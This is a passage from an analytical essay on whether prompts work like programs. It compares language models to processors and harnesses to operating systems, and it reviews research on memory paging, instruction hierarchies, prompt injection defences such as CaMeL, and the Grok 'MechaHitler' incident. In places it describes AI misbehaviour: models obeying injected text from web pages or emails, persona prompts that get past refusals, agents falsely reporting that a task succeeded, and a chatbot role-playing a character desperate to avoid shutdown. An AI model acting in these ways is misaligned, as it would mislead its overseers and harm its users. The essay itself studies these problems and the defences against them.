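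The neutrality instruction was such a test, and it mostly failed. GPT-4o's preference for its own name fell only from 94.3 to 83.5 per cent, and Gemini's hardly changed. Changing the stated identity had a much larger effect, but it shifted the preference to another company's model, which wouldn't help a hospital that wants impartial advice about chatbots. A better-worded prompt might work, but the prompt writer would have to find it by experiment, whereas a Python programmer can look up the effect of `end=""` in the manual.

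The known remedies for sycophancy and emergent misalignment mostly change the model's training or weights, not just its prompt. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI first changed its system prompt, which it said would reduce much of the harm quickly, and then restored the earlier weights. For emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues list three remedies, which are suppressing certain activations during fine-tuning, mixing harmless examples into the data, and training the model afterwards on a smaller number of harmless examples. A prompt may well reduce the rate of these behaviors too.

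Some dispositions persist because developers want them to. Wu and colleagues tested three of their models on 313 harmful requests under every belief, whether trained or given as a persona in the prompt, and the models refused 94 to 100 per cent of them. Persona prompts designed as attacks sometimes get past refusals, but developers treat that as a failure and train against it. Refusal is therefore unlike a default in a software library, which programmers are meant to be able to override.

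A prompt's author also can't override a default they don't know about. Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field, so a customer using a model with such a tendency would have had no reason to write a prompt against it.

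## The language model as an operating system

A prompt can't reliably override what a model learned in training, so other software has to limit what the model can do. On an ordinary computer, the operating system enforces such limits on programs. Karpathy and several others have compared the model to the operating system, which would mean that the model enforces its own limits.

### What an operating system does

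An operating system is the layer of software between programs and the hardware they share. Its central part, the kernel, has full control of the machine. Suppose the shop's computer runs the price program, a web browser and a music player at once. A processor core works on one program at a time, so the kernel gives each program short turns. After a few milliseconds, a hardware timer interrupts the running program, and the kernel saves the program's state and lets another continue.

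The kernel also divides up the memory. Each program uses its own range of addresses, which a table maps to physical memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. When memory runs short, the kernel moves pages to disk if no program has used them recently. If a program then tries to use one of them, the processor interrupts it with a page fault. The kernel fetches the page and the program repeats the instruction, with the same result as if the page had never left memory.

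Programs can't reach devices directly, so the line `print(total)` ends in a system call, a request for the kernel to write characters to the screen. The processor enforces this with two modes, user and kernel. Instructions that change the page tables or control a device run only in kernel mode, which a program can enter only at fixed points where the kernel checks the request. The processor also stops a music player from reading the browser's memory, regardless of how the player is written.

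### Is the model the kernel or the processor?

In his November talk *Intro to Large Language Models*, Karpathy (2023) presented the model as the kernel of a new kind of operating system. Willison (2023), in a blog note on the talk, described this as Karpathy expanding an earlier idea so that the model ties together tools, a file system, and input and output in several media. The following month, *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) worked out a similar scheme in detail. Earlier that year, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had compared the model to a processor and the code around it to a program.

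| Part of an ordinary computer | Karpathy, 2023 | Ge and colleagues | Beren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Model | Model | – |
| Processor | – | – | Model |
| Working memory | Context window | Context window | Prompt and context |
| Disk and files | Disk and internet | External storage | Database of text that the system can search |
| Devices | Tools | Hardware tools | Plugins, as drivers |
| Libraries | – | Software tools | – |
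| User's commands | – | Prompts | – |
| Application programs | – | Agents | Code that chains calls to the model |

All three match the context window with memory, but they disagree about which part of the computer the model corresponds to. A processor executes whatever instruction comes next and doesn't control which program runs or what that program may access. The kernel is a program that controls both, so if the model is only the processor, someone has to write the kernel.

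Karpathy later moved towards this view. In a March 2026 post quoted in panqiwei's *From Demon to OS*, he replied to Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, by comparing the model to the processor, the agent to the kernel and the harness to the whole operating system. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and determines when to call it again. He also called this processor "statistical and vague".

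Beren had already pointed out that weakness. He compared a prompt such as "summarise these documents" to a single processor instruction. Unlike a processor instruction, though, the prompt has no fixed specification, because a text has many valid summaries and nobody can say which is optimal. He expected people to need some equivalent of error-correcting codes before they could build long programs from such operations.

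### Moving text in and out of the context window

Memory is the part of the comparison that has led to working designs. Packer and colleagues built MemGPT in 2023, when the standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens. MemGPT keeps three things in the context window: fixed instructions, a notepad of important facts, and a queue of recent messages. Ordinary code counts the tokens and inserts a warning when the window is nearly full, so that the model can save facts to the notepad or to a database. When the window is full, the code replaces the oldest messages with a summary. The removed messages stay in storage, where the model can search them by calling a function.

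In a test that asked about details from earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent of questions correctly with only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. An operating system handles paging for an ordinary program, but in MemGPT the model does much of the paging itself, by choosing what to save and when to search.

Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, argues that most agents lack even this much. He compares them to computers before 1961, when the Atlas machine introduced automatic paging and programmers no longer had to swap pieces of their programs in and out by hand. He studied 857 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, all from one heavy user. Every call to the model resends the system prompt, the definitions of all 18 tools and the whole history, though the median session used only three of the tools. An average call sent 82,061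 tokens and got 88 back. Mason estimates that 21.8 per cent of the tokens sent were waste.

His system, Pichay, is a program that sits between the agent and the company's servers and edits each request on the way. It removes any tool result larger than 500 bytes after four more user turns. It discards the output of commands and searches entirely, but replaces a file's contents with a short note that gives the file's name and size, with an instruction to read the file again if needed. It counts a page fault when the model repeats a tool call whose result Pichay has removed. If the result was a file, Pichay then keeps it in the context for the rest of the session unless an edit changes the file.

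| Test | Items removed | Files among them | Page faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 29 recorded sessions | 1,393,000 | not reported | 354 |
| Live coding session | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Live session of 681 turns | 680 | 606 | 659 |

The replay gives a fault rate of 0.0254 per cent, which Mason takes as a sign that the policy is sound. This is weak evidence, because the replay only simulated the removals. The files were presumably still in the model's context when it made the recorded requests, so it would rarely have needed to read them again. The live sessions are more informative. In the shorter one, Pichay raised the free share of the context window from 7 to 43 per cent and caused one fault, which involved a plan that the model needed throughout.

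In the long session, the model needed more files at once than Pichay kept, so it read them, lost them and read them again until the session hit the company's limit on requests. Operating systems have the same problem, known as thrashing. Mason's headline figure, a reduction in context of up to 93 per cent, comes from this session. He points out that the size before removal included files the model had read again only because Pichay had removed them.

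Mason also compared the model's replies in 18 sessions with the full context and with old tool results removed. Three language models judged the replies. Of their 54 verdicts, 20 favoured the shortened context, 15 favoured the full one and 19 were ties. In two sessions, however, the model with the shortened context produced no text because the user's next message referred to something that only a removed result contained.

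Those two failures show that a mistake in managing a model's memory can change the result. In an operating system, a kernel that removes the wrong page only makes the program slower, because the processor always detects that the page is missing. A model can carry on without the missing text and give a worse answer, and Pichay records no fault unless the model asks for the file.

An operating system can also keep a page in memory without extra work, whereas a model processes every token in its context again at each call. In Mason's example, keeping a 5,000-token file in context for 20 turns requires processing 100,000 tokens, while reading it again requires processing only 5,000. This favours removing text early, but he adds that a page fault also requires another call over the whole context. If that context holds 100,000 tokens, the extra call alone uses as many tokens as Pichay saved by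 leaving the file out for 20 turns, ignoring discounts for cached text.

### Who schedules and who grants access

Ge and colleagues suggested that when users ask for more than the system's tools can handle, the model itself might schedule their prompts. In 2024, several of the same researchers presented AIOS, which uses ordinary code for scheduling instead. AIOS treats each model like a processor core. Agents send requests to its kernel, which divides them into calls to the model, storage or tools and queues the calls. The scheduler serves them in order of arrival or gives each a fixed slice of time.

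Time slices require AIOS to interrupt a model in the middle of a reply and resume it later. To do this, AIOS can save the text generated so far or, if it has access to the model's internals, the state of the generation process. The developers reported that agents ran up to 2.1 times as fast with AIOS as without it. Another part of AIOS checks whether an agent may use a resource and asks the user before operations that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

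More specialised systems have followed. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) cite AgentRM, a resource manager for agents; AC4A, an access-control system; and Quine, which runs agents as native processes of a Unix-like system, so an existing operating system can schedule them.

Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, also describe a prototype called rossoctl. It builds on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a group of machines. A small program beside each agent intercepts its outgoing tool calls, checks the agent's identity and permissions, and records what happened. The agent can't bypass this program, and developers don't have to rewrite the agent to use it.

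These systems divide the work in roughly the same way:

| Function | Done by ordinary code | Done by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Queues calls, interrupts them, counts tokens | Chooses the next step and judges when the task is finished |
| Memory | Removes, stores and restores text | Chooses what to save, search for or read again |
| Tools | Runs the tool and returns the result | Chooses the tool and what to ask of it |
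| Access | Checks permissions and blocks calls | May decline to make a call |

A model will usually follow an instruction in a shop's system prompt never to refund more than 100 dollars, but a check in the payment code that rejects larger amounts enforces the limit no matter what the model writes. The check limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't improve the decision itself.

### One stream for instructions and data

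*LLM OS*, a set of notes on Karpathy's ideas, compares the boundary between the system prompt and the user's turns to the one between an operating system's kernel and ordinary programs. Beren similarly saw GPT-4's system prompt as a hint of protected memory. Both boundaries are meant to keep a less trusted party from overriding a more trusted one, but they work very differently.

The software that runs a chat service can reliably mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the effect of these marks depends on training. Nothing in a standard transformer stops a sentence from a web page from influencing the calculation in the same way as a sentence from the system prompt, so the model has to learn which instructions to follow.

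Beren points out that an ordinary computer also keeps programs and data in one memory, and he calls the distinction between them a convention. Hardware can enforce this convention. The kernel can mark a page of memory so that the processor will not execute anything on it. If a letter open in a word processor contains the words "delete all files", no files are deleted, because the program treats the letter as characters to display.

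Zverev and colleagues proposed a formal measure of this separation in 2024. Let g(s, d) be the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs when s is in the place for instructions and d is in the place for data. Let x be an additional request, which the experimenter can put in either place. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

where D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, the plus sign joins texts, and E is the average over many examples. A model that ignored the boundary completely would respond identically in both cases and score zero.

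Companies seldom reveal all the probabilities, so the researchers also devised a version of the measure that needs only the model's output. Each added request is a harmless question whose answer contains a known word, and a program checks whether that word appears. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 such questions when they are among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 90 when they are in the data. It scores 33 per cent, because it left 30 of the 90 unanswered when they were in the data. None of the models tested scored high, and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5, so getting better at following instructions evidently doesn't make a model better at ignoring the ones in its data.

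In 2025, Zverev and another group of colleagues tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the network. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token before it enters the first layer, so the same word has a different form as data than as an instruction. After training, models with this change separated instructions from data much better and were about as useful as before. But the rotation only labels the tokens, and the model still has to learn from examples what to do with the label.

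OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace had relied on training alone in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above text returned by tools. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to respond as if it had never seen the instruction. The trained model was more robust on all their main tests, by up to 63 per cent, and also on kinds of conflict left out of the training. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

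Tests by other researchers showed that models still followed the ranking unreliably. *IHEval* (2025) contains 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank either agree or conflict. Every model did much worse on the conflicts, and the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of them correctly. *Control Illusion* (2025) used conflicts as simple as two incompatible rules about format. The models often favoured one kind of rule whatever its rank, and appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the division between system prompt and user. The later experiment by Geng and colleagues with phrases such as "executive sponsorship" fits this result. The newest models may well do better, but a higher score would still measure only how often they follow the ranking in a test, whereas a processor in user mode never executes a privileged instruction.

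### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an outside source, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction, even though nobody with authority over the system gave it. The name comes from SQL injection, a fault in websites that insert a visitor's text directly into commands written in the database language SQL. The database can then run part of that text as part of the command.

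Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command without the text, so the text can only fill the placeholder as a value.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a remedy for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argues that the SQL remedy relies on a database's distinction between commands and values, which a language model lacks because it only predicts the next token from other tokens. The centre compares a model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that has authority and lets someone without authority misuse it. It thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so it advises developers to limit what a system can do after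 a model has read untrusted text. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

The separation between instructions and data is also harder to specify for a model than for a database. A database should never treat a visitor's name as a command. But if a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the steps are both outside data and what the user wants done. Whether the agent should follow a given line depends on what the user meant, which ordinary code can't determine.

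Ordinary code can still restrict where information goes. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a small program to fulfil it. Another model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. The security guarantees come from a special Python interpreter, which runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks calls that break a written policy. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence.

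### What classical and cloud systems had that agents lack

Steinder and Franke compare agents with two earlier generations of platform. Classical operating systems let many programs share one machine, and the POSIX standard made those programs portable between versions of Unix. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes did the same for services that run on many machines. For each function of those systems, they ask what it guaranteed, whether the guarantee still holds for agents and what would have to change. They identify thirteen functions for an agent operating system. Six have partial prototypes, two have early proposals, and five remain open, with no agreed definition of what they should guarantee.

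Scheduling is one of the five open problems. A scheduler can stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, but it can't predict how many a task needs or easily recognise an agent that keeps revising its plan without making progress. Managing the context window is another. Kernels tend to remove from memory what programs haven't used lately, because programs usually return to what they used recently. But for an agent, as Steinder and Franke note, a fact from step 1 may be crucial at step 19. They contrast this with Bélády's algorithm, which gives the fewest possible page faults for a known sequence of requests. Real kernels don't know the future sequence either, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. The kernel's advantage is that a wrong guess only causes a delay.

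Existing systems handle permissions better, because they can already establish which program is making a request. But administrators assign permissions in advance, while an agent chooses its tools as it works. Steinder and Franke want permissions to depend on the agent's current goal, the step it has reached and the data it has already read. They also want the platform to identify which actions are irreversible. In their example, an agent interprets "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. A platform that classified the deletion as irreversible could require higher authority before running it. They acknowledge that conventional software has the same gap, since a script can also send an email that nobody can recall.

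Rules about behaviour are harder to enforce. SELinux, a security system for Linux, checks each system call against rules in a formal language, and the check always gives a definite answer. A rule against revealing personal information has to apply to English sentences, so current guardrails often use another language model to classify them, which makes the enforcement as uncertain as the behaviour being checked. Steinder and Franke conclude that people will have to approve some actions and accept some risk.

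Failures can also go unnoticed. Kubernetes restarts a service that stops responding, but an agent may respond promptly and be wrong, or report success on a task it hasn't completed. Running it again with the same input may not reproduce the fault. Steinder and Franke propose logs that the agent can't alter, trial runs before real actions, and saved states to return to. They don't claim that rossoctl or any other current project supplies all of these.

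### Which software deserves the name

The language model is more like a processor than an operating system, and AIOS and Karpathy's revised scheme treat it as one. It makes a poor operating system because, although it chooses steps and tools, it can't force another program to give up the processor, and other text may overcome its tendency to refuse an action. Unlike a processor, however, it has no exact specification for a kernel to rely on.

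The harness is more like an operating system than the language model is. In systems such as AIOS and Pichay, ordinary code puts calls in order, moves text in and out of the context window, runs tools and blocks actions the agent has no permission to take. Steinder and Franke say that an operating system for agents is infrastructure, not an AI model, and that the platform must "enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

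A harness usually runs as an ordinary program on Linux, macOS or Windows, which still controls the hardware and keeps the harness apart from other programs. The harness can be an operating system only in the looser sense in which people use the term for Kubernetes, as a platform that other software can depend on. Most current harnesses fall short of that, because an agent written for one framework generally won't run on another and no common standard defines what each must guarantee. The best harnesses are early attempts to build such a platform on top of the existing operating system.

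## Whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or the model

A harness can block a refund that the shop's assistant should never have approved, but the owner still has to decide whether to rewrite her prompt or change to another model. People who regard the prompt as a program have a ready answer, which comes from a short argument:

1. A script's aims belong to the script, not to the interpreter that runs it.
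2. A model stands to its prompt as an interpreter stands to a script.
3. Therefore, the aims that appear in a model's output belong to its prompt.

An aim in this sense is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards, whether or not anything wants it. A script that deletes old files every night has the aim of keeping the disk clear, and it still has that aim if its owner runs it on a different Python interpreter, such as PyPy instead of CPython.

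The first premise is true of most scripts, though a script can also take its aims from software that it calls. These two lines get a move from a chess engine:

```
move = engine.choose(board)
print(move)
```

If a two-line program calls a chess engine and prints its moves, the moves tend towards checkmate, though neither line mentions it. If the programmer swaps in an engine for losing chess, where players try to lose their pieces, the same two lines print moves that give pieces away. The engine is a program too, so one could argue that the aim still belongs to some script. But the engine's counterpart in a language model is something in the weights, and an aim that comes from the weights doesn't belong to the prompt.

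The second premise is true if it means only that a text can set the task for a fixed model. But the conclusion also depends on the model being a neutral interpreter, and the model's priors and dispositions are evidence against that.

Models come closer to neutrality on some prompts than on others, so only an experiment can show where a particular behaviour comes from.

### The substitution test

An experimenter learns more from the substitution test by also running several prompts on each model. If a behaviour stays the same on every competent model, it comes from the prompt. If it appears under many prompts but only on one model, it comes from that model.

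Ordinary interpreters pass this test, with documented exceptions. In Python 2, `5/2` gives 2, and in Python 3 it gives 2.5. The price program uses `//`, which works the same way in both versions. If it used `price / 5` instead, an input of 52 would give 62 in Python 2 and 62.4 in Python 3. Python's developers announced this change in 2001, seven years before Python 3 came out, and a programmer who reads the announcement can tell in advance which lines will behave differently.

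For a language model, suppose a researcher measures how often the shop's assistant recommends a warranty that the customer doesn't need. Prompt 1 doesn't mention warranties, and prompt 2 tells the assistant to maximise sales. These rates are invented:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Prompt 2 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Difference between prompts | 53 points | 20 points | |

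On average, changing the prompt adds 36.5 points and changing the model adds 21.5, which together account for the full 58-point rise from 2 to 60 per cent. These averages would assign 63 per cent of the problem to the prompt and 37 per cent to the model, but they don't describe what happens in any one shop. Adding the line about sales while using model A causes a rise of 53 points, and moving from model A to model B while keeping prompt 1 causes a rise of 38.

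The effect of each factor, the prompt or the model, depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same point about genes and environment in 1974. When two causes interact, a researcher can say what difference each makes in given circumstances, but there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

Researchers often report shares of variance, with a separate share for the interaction between prompt and model. In the invented table, the prompt accounts for 64 per cent of the variance, the model for 22 and the interaction for 13. These shares also depend on which prompts and models the researcher chose to compare. If prompt 2 were only a paraphrase of prompt 1, the prompt's share might be close to zero, even with the same two models.

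In real models, too, the prompt's influence depends on which behaviour is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36.4 per cent of the variance in originality to the prompt, 40.9 per cent to the choice of model and 10.6 per cent to differences between runs of the same model. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance, the model for 51.3 per cent and differences between runs for 33.7 per cent.

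In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts for qualities such as integrity. Differences between the texts accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Consistent differences between the models accounted for 33.4 per cent, and disagreements that changed from text to text, including any noise, accounted for the remaining 32.2 per cent.

### Moving a prompt to another model

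In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around the code. Other researchers objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The change in behaviour is what matters for attribution, because it could stop a customer's software from working overnight with its prompt unchanged.

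Prompts can also carry useful content from one model to another. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Program with Natural Language*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo build up a set of written instructions by studying its own mistakes on a task. They then gave the finished text to GPT-4, whose scores rose on all five tasks they tried, by between 0.7 and 8 points. One task was to join the last letters of five words:

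| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| With the instructions | 75.2% | 88.6% |

The instructions raised the older model's score by 30.6 points and the newer one's by 3.2, though the newer model already did well without them. This somewhat supports the interpreter comparison, because a text written for one model helped another. However, deleting a repeated sentence from the instructions sometimes lowered the score, which is less like a program. In the price program, repeating the line that calculates `total` makes no difference.

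Software that tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best has since made such comparisons common. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts tuned on chess puzzles between models in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent.

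Moving prompts between models had less effect in other studies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that scores on a test of whether one statement follows from another fell by an average of 1.4 points when models used system prompts tuned for other models. The models kept 90.4 per cent of their original answers, so the borrowed prompts changed little. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned on the smaller Flash model raised the larger Pro model's score on one task from 72.5 to 80 per cent, while Flash reached 91 per cent with the same instructions.

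The difference between specifying a procedure and locating one in the weights may explain some of this. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt down to the least that still worked on a given model, then tried the remnant on five others. The remnant from Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7 per cent accuracy on the other models, while the one from Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five. Remnants that still contained more information tended to work better on other models. A remnant that works on only one model plausibly locates a procedure in that model's weights, where other models have something different or nothing.

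The direction of a prompt's effect seems to depend on the combination of prompt and model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) describes a search for a feature of the text alone or the model alone that would predict it, such as prompts that work well on every model or models that respond to every prompt. None of the candidates held up. The paper also cites a 2022 result by Yao Lu and colleagues, in which the same worked examples in the same order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent on another.

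Developers now treat moving a prompt to a new model as a separate task. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) calls this prompt migration and defines it as searching for the prompt with the lowest error on the new model, among those that preserve what worked in the old prompt. Its example is a move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Programmers migrating code from Python 2 to Python 3, by contrast, had a published list of differences to work from.

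Some lines in a prompt make sense only for one model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, which forbid any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Presumably the model tended to bring them up. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude 4 couldn't manage the simplest copyediting. The cause was an old ChatGPT system prompt that the user had pasted in, which made Claude say almost nothing.

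For some behaviours, changing the model makes little difference. The three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) had compliance rates of 93.8, 94.5 and 97.1 per cent after a test that put them under pressure. When the researchers moved an agent and its saved state to Gemma, it behaved more like it had on the old model, but an agent moved to GLM in the same way behaved more like GLM without saved state.

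### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening. A few days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to the code around the model, which it said had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes xAI's statement that the cause was upstream of the bot and "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

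xAI said it had found the lines responsible through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to engage users, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included.

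An ablation changes the prompt and keeps the model the same. In the invented table, that means comparing the two figures for model A without using model B. xAI's experiments could therefore show that the three lines made the difference for Grok, but they couldn't rule out that the model contributed too. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model can copy a user's tone without adopting hateful views. In one exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's replies on X, Grok swore back at a user who had sworn at it, while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

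xAI may have meant only that nobody changed the weights that night. That would explain why the trouble started when it did, and it's compatible with the public evidence. thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, noted that by all reports so far only the public account misbehaved, while the private version of Grok did not. If both used the same weights, something around the model must have made the difference. But many readers will have taken the statement to mean that the model was blameless, in which case any other model would have posted similar things under the same instructions.

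Outside observers doubted that a prompt could be enough, though they were considering a different line from the three xAI later named. They first suspected a public instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which xAI removed on the day of the incident, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). thezvi was very confident that adding this instruction to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had such an effect. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. Both men were judging from experience and had not tested anything.

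Training could have contributed to the posts. Musk had asked users of X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material, but nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained on it, according to CBS News. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* says that xAI discloses too little about Grok's training for outsiders to see how the company controls the model. The following day xAI replaced the Grok 3 version with Grok 4, according to PolitiFact, so anyone who tried to reproduce the posts on the live service after that was probably testing different weights.

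A proper test would run the complete prompt of 8 July, together with the threads Grok was answering, with and without the three lines. It would use that day's Grok model and comparable models from other companies. If Grok's rate of hateful replies stayed high without the lines, xAI would be wrong that the lines caused the change in behaviour. If the rate fell without them, and the other models did about as badly as Grok when given the lines, the broad reading of xAI's statement would be right. If Grok's rate fell but the other models stayed near zero even with the lines, the lines would have triggered the replies only in combination with Grok's weights. xAI could run the Grok part of this test, but its statement gave no rates, and nobody appears to have published a test of the same lines on other models.

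Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes a CNN correspondent's experiment with Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. All three gave straightforward, non-hateful answers when the correspondent asked whether people should be careful around Jews. When the correspondent requested the answer in an "edgy, white nationalist tone", Gemini and ChatGPT refused and Grok complied. This was a television demonstration, and each assistant also had its own company's system prompt, so the difference may not come from the weights.

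Later tests of Grok gave mixed results. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL said Elon Musk was the Henry Ford* reports that the Anti-Defamation League tested six models and found Grok the least able to counter antisemitic and extremist claims. The six models included GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the testing took place after xAI had removed the three lines. But in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok condemned Nazism as firmly as possible at every turn, even to a user who said that history judges the Nazis too harshly.

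xAI has not attributed every problem to instructions. When Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, the company said that "a fix to the underlying model" was in progress, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok 4 also gave its surname as Hitler, apparently because it had searched the web and found coverage of the earlier incident. xAI dealt with that by editing the prompt, as Willison (2025) records, so that Grok would not trust outside sources about its own identity.

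Outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, collected answers to the same questions under two system prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the averages. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. In their experiment with Grok 4, the test flagged all 37 pairs in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. But the method assumes that the model stays fixed. If a company retrained its model between the two sets of answers, the test could also flag a difference, and the auditor would not know whether the prompt or the model had changed.

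### Characters and the model that runs them

A more careful variant of the attribution argument assigns aims to the characters in the text rather than to the prompt. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator and that the characters in its text are things it simulates. Just as the laws of physics apply equally to foxes and rabbits, a base model can write both sides of a debate on capital punishment, and its training rewarded it equally for predicting supporters and opponents. On this view, any aim in the debate belongs to one of the debaters, not to the model that simulates them.

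Murray Shanahan developed a similar view in *Nature* in 2023 with McDonell and Reynolds, who had written the early paper on prompt programming. They describe a chatbot as playing a role and illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions until the user gives up, and then names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The conversation had narrowed the possibilities without settling on one object, and sampling picked one of those that remained.

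This view accounts for results that would be hard to explain if a model had a fixed set of aims. For example, a single false sentence about its identity made GPT-4o favour a rival company's model.

The analogy with physics holds up well for base models. In physics, the laws and the complete state of the world at one moment determine how things develop, but a prompt supplies only a small part of that state, and the weights have to fill in the rest. *Alignment fine tuning is character writing* gives the example of a model told to answer as a fictional woman, based on a 300-word description that mentioned she was half French. In reply to the first message, she started talking about wine and cheese for no apparent reason. The weights supplied the link from being half French to wine and cheese, so even an invented character's behaviour comes partly from the model.

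The view fits assistants less well, because post-training has made one character the default. Some versions of Sega's Master System, a games console of the 1980s and 1990s, had a built-in game that started if there was no cartridge in the slot. A parent who objected to that game could fairly have complained about the console, even though its processor would have run any other game equally well. Similarly, when an assistant flatters its users without instructions to, the flattery may belong to a character, but the company ships that character with the model.

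A cartridge also replaces the built-in game completely, since the game and the processor are separate parts. In an assistant, the same weights run the simulation and contain the default character. When Lu and colleagues used system prompts to make models play lawyers, the models often still described themselves as language models. Nobody has found a way to remove the Assistant and leave a neutral simulator. The base model from before post-training has different weights, and it too is more likely to produce some characters than others.

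Shanahan and his co-authors did not think role play made a system harmless. If a chatbot that can send emails and move money plays a character who is desperate to avoid being shut down, any emails it sends or payments it makes in that role are real.

### Cause and responsibility

Saying that a behaviour comes from the model does not mean that the model is to blame. The extra password in Thompson's experiment came from the compiler, but Thompson was responsible for it. The phrase "the aims belong to the prompt" sounds like a claim about causes, but people use it to decide who is at fault.

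In the Grok incident, the distinction between prompt and weights makes little difference to blame, because xAI wrote the instructions, trained the model and ran the account. The distinction does matter for prevention. If the three lines in the prompt did harm only in combination with Grok's training, deleting them won't remove a tendency that other lines could trigger.

Responsibility is harder to settle when different companies supply the prompt and the model. Suppose the shop's owner keeps prompt 1 and her supplier replaces model A with model B, so that unwanted warranty recommendations rise from 2 to 40 per cent. The new model caused the rise, but whether the supplier is to blame depends on other things, such as whether it knew of the tendency and warned its customers. If it did warn them and she ignored it, much of the fault is hers, even though the model change caused the rise. An owner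 who writes prompt 2 is in a worse position because she asked for more sales. She can't excuse herself by pointing out that a different model might not have recommended unwanted warranties in response to the same prompt.

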